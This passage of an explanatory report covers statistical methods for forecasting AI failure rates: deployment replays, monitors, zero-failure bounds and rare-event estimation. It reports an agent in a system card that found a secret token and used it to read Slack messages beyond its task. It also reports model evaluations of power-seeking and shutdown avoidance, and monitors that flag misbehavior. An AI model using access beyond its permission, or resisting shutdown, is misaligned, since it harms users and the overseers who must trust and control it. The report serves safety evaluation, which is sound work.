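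The average depends on very few categories because the score gives the most weight to common failures, so this result is not strong evidence that the simulation is useless. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking then turned the average against it. If one or two outcomes had been different, the average could easily have favored the simulation.

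The researchers point out that the simulation did better where it mattered. It had a smaller error than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. But dividing the categories this way determines much of the result in advance, because the old rate must be off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also can't tell before release which group a category will fall into.

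The developer can see where the simulation disagrees with the old rate. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of 1.5 or more. The forecast was more accurate in four of them, and the old rate was more accurate in the other four. Such a disagreement is a good reason to investigate but not, on this evidence, to prefer the simulation.

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, but the other five were all too low, which is the worse direction for a safety method. A cautious developer might use the higher of the forecast and the old rate. In hindsight, this rule would have kept every underestimate for GPT-5.4 below a factor of four, but it would also have caused some false alarms.

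### Revisions and corrections

The team registered the forecasts in the main analysis after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. It had publicly registered its first forecasts and its scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The two weeks of conversations used to check them were over by then, but nobody on the team looked at those results until April 21.

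The researchers later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their method with. Both had favored the simulation. A programming error had made the forecasts from the difficult prompts worse than they should have been. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's registered rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Since GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, the wrong figure made "no change" look like a much worse forecast than it was.

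The p-values changed at each stage:

| Version of the analysis | Simulation against the old rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from April 20, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with corrected comparison figures | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying error alone explains the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The advantage over difficult prompts became significant only after the April revision, and the corrections then removed most of its apparent strength. Because the team made those corrections after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

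That figure is also based on only nine categories. The test takes the nine differences in score, reverses their signs in all 512 possible combinations, and counts how many favor the simulation at least as much as the real data do. There were 24, which gives 24/512 = 0.047.

The difficult prompts were a weak baseline in any case. They come from a deliberately unusual set of conversations, so the team had to convert each test score into a rate by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. A line has two adjustable numbers, so three results give very little evidence of whether it fits well. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

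None of this suggests bad faith. Keeping the outcomes hidden prevented the team from adjusting the April forecasts to fit them, and anyone can see the corrections because the researchers published all three stages. But the April forecasts show what OpenAI could have learned in March from an improved replay, not what it knew when it released the model. A stronger test would be to register forecasts for the next release and keep the software unchanged.

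### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't behave like the real product, or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. If the replay were perfectly faithful, this would reproduce the actual rate. The total error is then a product of two factors:

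actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations).

The first factor measures how unfaithful the replay is, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same on both sides. The second measures the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the replay software are the same. The two errors can partly cancel. If the first factor is 3 and the second is 0.5, the forecast is off by a factor of only 1.5.

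The largest errors came mostly from the unfaithful replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5) in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and it has since fixed this. That explanation is plausible for a failure that depends on how a browser tool behaves, but only new forecasts can confirm it.

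It is good news if the replay is the main problem, because engineers can improve a replay, while nobody can make users ask next month's questions today. They can also check part of it before release. The current model's actual rates are already known, so a developer can replay that model on its own conversations and see whether the rates match. GPT-5.2's harassment rate in the replay was 37.6 per 100,000, when its actual rate was 56.0. Someone who noticed this could have scaled the old rate by the simulated change instead of using the simulated rate itself:

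56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4.

This is much closer to the eventual 63.4 than the official forecast of 36.5 was. The adjustment would not have helped in every category, though. Over the nine categories with the necessary figures, it lowers the typical error only from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. A new model that uses its tools differently could also fail to follow the pattern.

Conversations changed less between models than one might fear, but the models were successive releases in one family, a few months apart. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found signs that it is best to start from the most recent conversations, because failure rates change even while the model stays the same. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI likewise cautions that its replay-based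 rates reflect one point in time, since both user traffic and its own processing change.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are much harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. If the developer connects the new model to the live systems, the model may leak data or delete something, which is the kind of harm being forecast.

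Williams and colleagues got around this by using a second AI model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model generates a realistic result. It can draw on the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. It can also run harmless commands on the copied code and return the real results. The record of the original task lets it reproduce tool failures, such as a service that briefly stopped responding, which matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior.

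The team tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. It showed another model, acting as judge, pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated transcript 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5 percent of the time when it used all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

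A judge that cannot tell two transcripts apart may just be a poor judge, and here GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator. GPT-5.4's similar rates of misbehavior in the simulation and in real internal use, just about within the margins of error, are better evidence. They show that the replay can reproduce an existing model's known rates, but not that it can forecast a new agent's rates. The simulation for GPT-5.5 predicted more misbehavior in most categories.

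OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI monitor looked for serious misbehavior, defined as behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 63 and 135 per 100,000 tasks.

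That is a reduction of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30 to 70 percent, so Astra very probably did better on these tasks. The simulated transcripts were a little less convincing this time, and the judge mistook them for real ones in 42.6 percent of pairs. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Sol's did. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so Astra did not do better in every category.

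OpenAI presents these figures as a comparison of two models and an additional signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. This seems right, because a simulator fault that affects both models equally would largely cancel out in the comparison but would carry over in full to a claim that Astra seriously misbehaves in 63 of every 100,000 tasks.

### Forecasts from public conversations

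ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. They can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' actual failure rates.

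The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of 11. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold for forecasts based on WildChat and 1.75-fold for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outsider can therefore estimate the rate of a common chat failure about as accurately as an engineer can fill in a typical LOPA worksheet. Establishing this required OpenAI's private data, and nobody has shown that it holds for other companies' models.

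The forecasts were again least accurate for behavior that resembles an agent's work. Six of the 19 categories mostly involve tools and long tasks, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The WildChat conversations were mostly short. About two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader made little difference to the error on average, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

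Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models into invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. This may be because ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary failures too, such as making things up or complying too readily. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

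### Common failures and catastrophic ones

Deployment simulation gives assessors a usable frequency for common failures in chat. Each failure has a written definition, the data come from conditions close to those of deployment, and anyone with access to the logs can check the forecast within weeks. The uncertainty needs more care. A range of a factor of two in either direction would have covered three quarters of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but the error for calculator hacking was far larger.

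There is less evidence that the audit can find new kinds of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before release if it had existed then. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it is a single, fairly common behavior that they already knew about. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of failure, but it was designed to find only those with rates above about 3 per 100,000.

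This method can't be credibly extended to catastrophic failures. The rarest category in the GPT-5.4 forecasts occurred about twice in 100,000 turns. A disaster that occurs once in a billion turns would be about 20,000 times rarer, and a million replays would almost certainly contain no example of it. The method's accuracy for harassment or invented facts wouldn't help, because those forecasts are credible only through comparison with hundreds of real cases, and a catastrophe would have no such cases.

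More replays would not solve the whole problem, because the worst failures may need circumstances that the sample leaves out. The ChatGPT study excluded coding agents, for example, and its conversations came from people using the previous model, who had no reason to try things that only the next one can do. The Hugging Face break-in depended on agents leaving each other messages on a shared server. A replay that gives one agent an old task, with another model simulating the server, includes no other agents for it to exchange messages with.

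## What a test without failures can show

If a developer runs a million test tasks and sees no catastrophic failures, the test supports an upper limit on the rate of such failures. That limit is looser than most people expect, and it depends on the tasks being independent of one another.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would take extraordinary luck. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

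(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

When a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true failure rate. If assessors repeated the whole test many times and calculated a new bound each time, the true rate would exceed the bound in no more than 5 percent of the repetitions.

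A million clean trials give an upper bound of 3 failures per million. A service that performs a billion actions a day could have that rate and fail 3,000 times a day. The true rate could also be a thousand times lower, or zero, and the test can't distinguish these cases. The test covers only as many actions as the service performs in about 86 seconds.

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95 percent bound by a little more than half, to 4.7/n, and three failures raise it to 7.8/n.

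If the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound for a million trials doubles to 6 per million.

### The smallest failure an audit can rule out

Looking for unknown kinds of failure is harder than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues registered a rule for their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. It specified how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be before they could rule it out.

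They assumed that the audit would be certain to notice a new type of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new types. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5 percent, they set the chance of missing each one at a tenth of that, or 0.5 percent. The limit is then the rate at which 700,000 turns would have a 0.5 percent chance of containing fewer than ten cases.

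Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. Under that distribution, a count of nine or fewer has a probability of 0.5 percent when the average is 20. The limit is therefore

20 / 700,000 = 2.86 per 100,000 turns.

The rule of three would have given 3 / 700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000. Allowing for ten types raises the numerator from 3 to 5.3, and requiring ten cases instead of one raises it further, to 20.

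At a million turns a day, a new failure just below the limit would occur about 29 times a day, or 10,000 a year. Some failures OpenAI already tracks are rarer than the limit. GPT-5.2, for example, produced extremist content 0.8 times per 100,000 turns. A new failure with that rate would appear five or six times on average in 700,000 turns, with only about a 6 percent chance of reaching ten cases.

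Even the limit of 2.86 per 100,000 holds only if the audit never misses a type of failure that appears ten times. If the audit recognizes only half of the individual cases and still needs to recognize ten to detect the type, the limit doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it can't recognize a type of failure at all, no number of conversations is enough to set a limit on that type's frequency.

### When a million runs are not a million trials

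Both calculations assume independent trials, and tests of AI models often violate this assumption. Because a model's answers vary, a developer may run it many times on each prompt. Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts with 100 runs each. A prompt that triggers misbehavior will probably do so in many of its 100 runs, while a harmless prompt will do so in none. The repeated runs therefore show how the model responds to those 10,000 prompts, but they provide much less information about prompts outside the test.

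Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They correct for it with the correlation ρ between two results from the same group, which here means two runs on the same prompt. It is 0 if one run is no help in predicting another and 1 if all runs on a prompt turn out the same way. If a single run has variance σ², the average of m runs on one prompt has variance

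(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With independent runs it would be σ²/m, so the correlation inflates the variance by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For a clean test of a million runs, with m = 100, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
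|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| 0.01 | 503,000 | 6 per million |
| 0.1 | 92,000 | 33 per million |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 150 per million |
| 1 | 10,000 | 300 per million |

These bounds are approximate because the formula corrects the variance of an average, while the rule of three applies to a count of zero. An assessor also can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, since every result is the same. The assessor can use a value estimated from a more common failure of the same model, or can assume that ρ is 1 and count prompts instead of runs, which is safer and hard to dispute.

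Prompts can resemble one another too. If someone has an AI model write 200 variants of each of 50 scenarios, the test has 10,000 different prompts. With a correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same scenario, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.3), or about 165, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 1.8 percent. Adding 50 scenarios would lower the bound far more than adding 10,000 variants of the existing ones.

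OpenAI's random sample of real conversations comes much closer to independence, although a heavy user may contribute several of them. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board around the time of the Hugging Face break-in were far from independent, so a week without misbehavior on that board would have been closer to one trial without a failure than to 1,200.

### A billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced the limits of failure-free tests decades ago. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert this to one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend the target in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If one critical system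 failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours by the rule of three, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would be poor evidence of the rate.

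Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for very long tests. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet its reliability target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

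An AI service with 100,000 copies running at once would accumulate 3 billion hours in 3.4 years. A fault that occurs once every 5,000 years on one machine would occur 20 times a year across the copies. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They added that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, as it does for a long agent task.

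The arithmetic is less discouraging for AI than it was for flight control. But a developer would probably replace the model several times in 3.4 years, since OpenAI's deployment study covered four successive models in about eight months.

Industries that could not demonstrate such low rates worked around the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that the aviation guidelines of the time, as well as IEC 61508, prescribed development practices for software instead of a numerical limit on errors, because no method could verify one. British nuclear guidance did not allow a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻⁴ to be assumed for safety-critical software, however good the software appeared. Supporting a PFD of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible to test. Designers can then add separate safeguards to reach the safety they need.

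### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to see what happens when the exposure does accumulate. At the RAND Corporation in 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the requirement was

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

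Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. At the time of the study, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before putting the cars on sale.

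One member of a mailing list for safety engineers complained that this analysis put simplistic assumptions into basic formulas. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called it a straightforward argument that assumes the system and its use stay the same. The conclusion follows for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for. It accumulated those miles by carrying passengers, so most of the safety evidence came after the public had started using the cars.

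The evidence on serious injuries is strong. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 55 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes over 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 7.8 / 271.3, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. An outside analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81 percent fewer injury crashes of any severity over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's own figure is 82 percent.

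Three of Waymo's five cities had no serious crashes at all. Waymo lists each of them as 100 percent better than human drivers, but the rule of three gives very different results:

| City | Million miles | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, so the cars could be worse than human drivers in Atlanta despite their perfect record there. Over the same distance in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes on average, and about a 15 percent chance of having none.

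Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo has driven too few miles to show, by this test, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than the average American driver. Its headline comparison puts fatal crashes in the same category as serious injuries, so at most about three of the crashes it counts can have been fatal. If none were, the upper bound is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national figure of 1.09. If all three were, it is 2.9. Showing a rate below the national figure would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one.

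The national figure is also a poor comparison. It counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, and it includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its human benchmarks. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's own data include no appreciable snow and, according to Quartz (2026), come only from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

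Waymo's cars still probably kill fewer people, because a car that avoids nearly all violent collisions avoids most of the ways a car can kill someone. If serious crashes were fatal as often as they are with human drivers, deaths would have fallen by about 95 percent. But that estimate relies on an assumption about how crashes happen, which the miles driven do not test. The assumption would be false if a rare fault caused few minor injuries and an occasional death.

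Strigini's condition that the system not change is a further difficulty, because Waymo approves its software release by release and the 271 million miles were driven over several years. Waymo uses other methods to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, then uses the driving record to check whether those methods work. This seems a sensible approach for AI developers, whose systems change even faster.

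### What prior knowledge adds

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes into account what an assessor knew before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives a probability for what people want to know, such as whether the system will run for the next year without failing.

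They first considered an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a clean period t₀, the probability of a further clean period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a billion hours without a failure, the chance of another billion without one is therefore only 50%. For the developer with a million failure-free trials, the chance of getting through a single day of a billion actions without a failure is about one in a thousand.

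An assessor who starts out more confident in a system gets a better reliability estimate, but most of that estimate comes from the initial confidence. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failing. With one suitable prior, the assessor had already put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by four percentage points.

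Another weakness is that few people can honestly state a probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10 million", and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than ε, and let b be the higher rate that the test is supposed to rule out. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because any lower rate would make a clean test more likely and so strengthen the case. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to pass the test. After n clean trials, the probability that the true rate is no higher than b is then at least

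θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nb)].

Suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent sure that the rate is no higher than 1 per million (b), and its prior belief concerns a rate ten times lower (ε). The number of clean trials it needs depends on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per million | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
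| 95% | none |

The rule of three requires 3 million failure-free trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. A prior confidence, θ, of 90 percent reduces that number by a factor of 3.6, while a θ of 50 percent doesn't reduce it at all. At 95 percent, the developer needs no test, because it has already assumed the confidence that the test was meant to establish. The method guards against overconfidence about the parts of the prior that nobody specified, but not against a θ that is too high.

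The prior therefore needs evidence of its own, and a developer's track record is an obvious source. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded k times out of k, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (k + 1) / (k + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 9/10, the 90 percent in the table. They warn that this estimate is probably too favorable to the developer, because it treats each new product as similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. That assumption is especially doubtful for a model that can do things its predecessors could not.

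Each of the eight earlier models would also have to be a verified success. By the rule of three, showing that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1 per million takes 30 million trials without a failure. Verifying all eight would therefore take 240 million trials and save only about 2 million on the ninth. Ordinary use could easily supply those trials, but only if someone had graded it well enough to notice failures.

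## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

A test with no failures treats all acceptable outputs alike, even though some came much closer to failing. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and then picking one, partly by chance. An assessor who can read those probabilities may learn that a model that gave a harmless reply had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful one. Since 2024, researchers have used this kind of information to estimate failure probabilities as low as one in a billion.

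### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model can fail on an input once and handle it properly the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore define a query's elicitation probability, e(x), as the chance that the model's reply to query x shows the behavior in question. If Q(x) is again the chance that the next query is x, then

failure rate = the sum of Q(x) × e(x) over every x.

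A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one query in a million always causes the failure, or that every query causes it one time in a million. Users would encounter the same number of failures either way. In the first case, the developer could block the query after finding it. In the second, there is no particular query to block, but the developer can study the failure by repeating any query enough times.

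Testing a model once per request can miss harmful replies that appear when the same request is repeated many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable token at each step, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of them. When it chose tokens partly by chance and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

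Sending each request 10,000 times also gives the grader 10,000 chances to make a mistake. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag at least one reply to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo result suggests that the grader is better than that, since only 17.9 percent of requests had a flagged reply. If false alarms are spread evenly over the requests, their rate can be at most 2 per 100,000. That rate would account for no more than 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, so most of the increase is probably real, unless the grader misreads Llama's replies more often than Olmo's.

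### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures in large-scale use from a small test. They measure the probability that each test query elicits the failure, look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the test gets larger, and assume that the rise continues.

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line to the points. It then extends the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would include, and converts the resulting scores back into probabilities.

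Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability marks roughly the top 1 percent of queries, and the highest marks the top 0.1 percent. If these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, a line through the two points gives:

| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| Top 0.1% | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| Top 0.01% | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
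| Top 0.001% | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |

The score rises by 0.41 each time the share falls tenfold. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore have about a 1.7 percent chance of eliciting the behavior. The double logarithm keeps the forecast below 100 percent. Extending a line through the ordinary logarithms of the probabilities would instead give a forecast of 100 percent at the top 0.001 percent of queries and more than 100 percent for anything rarer.

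The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 minus the product of (1 − e(x)) over all of them. In the example, this chance is a little over 10 percent for 100,000 queries, or roughly one failure per million queries, because many queries with tiny probabilities add to the risk from the worst one. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries without a failure would show only that the rate is below 3,000 per million. The more precise estimate depends partly on better measurements and partly on the assumption that the line stays straight.

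The straight line has some basis in theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest of many scores follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this plot. They chose it by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and they support it mainly by showing that the forecasts work.

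The main experiments covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the instructions. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ by counting would take far too many replies, so the researchers picked one sentence that gives the dangerous information and calculated the probability that the tested model would produce it, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

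When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of deployment sizes, with test sets of 1,000 queries, 72 percent were. The average error over this wider range was about twentyfold, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a hundredfold on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Erring high is better for a safety method, but the researchers point out that 34 percent is also a bias, since an unbiased forecast would be too low half the time.

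The probability that a model produces one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm, because the model can give the same instructions in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 full replies per query and checking each for a key ingredient or step. The forecasts were off by only about 1.5-fold on average. This was an easier problem, however, because the smallest nonzero probability measurable with 500 replies is 0.2 percent, so the possible errors spanned a much narrower range.

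The researchers also tested misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many different instructions about its role. From tests in which no instruction had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer, they forecast how often an instruction would do so. These forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, while forecasts based on the bell curve were off by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers caution that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

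None of these forecasts extends more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a service with a billion queries a day would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but the line depends on just ten points, and extrapolation magnifies small errors in them. If the highest probability in the example had been 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the top 0.001 percent would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 percent, so an error of about threefold in that probability would change the forecast about sixfold.

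### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful reply to a query, not just of one fixed sentence. They use importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often, and then give each reply a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let P(y) be the probability of reply y under the original model and A(y) its probability under the altered one, and let h(y) be 1 if the grader calls the reply harmful and 0 if not. With N replies from the altered model,

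estimate = (1/N) × the sum of h(y) × P(y) / A(y).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply one time in 10,000 and the altered model does so one time in five, with every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely as before. Out of 500 replies from the altered model, about 100 would be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 / 2,000 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. Its standard error would be about 9 percent. Sampling the original model directly would take about 1.25 million replies to reach the same precision, and 500 replies would most likely contain no failures.

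Real savings are smaller, because no alteration makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the relative variance of such an estimate as

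[(1 − r) + D] / (rN),

where r is the share of the altered model's replies that are failures, and D measures how unevenly the alteration has amplified different failures. In the ideal example D was zero. If an assessor pushes the altered model harder, r goes up, but D may go up much faster.

A large D is dangerous because the assessor may not notice it. Suppose the harmful replies are of two kinds, each with a probability of 0.00005 under the original model. The altered model gives the first kind 20 percent of the time but the second only once in 100,000 replies, less often than the original does. A sample of 500 would almost always contain about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate would then be about half the true value, and it would look stable across repetitions. About once in 200 repetitions, a failure of the second kind would appear with a weight of 5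 and push the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The method is unbiased only in the sense that the average over all possible repetitions equals the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that no check on the observed weights can rule out such unseen failures.

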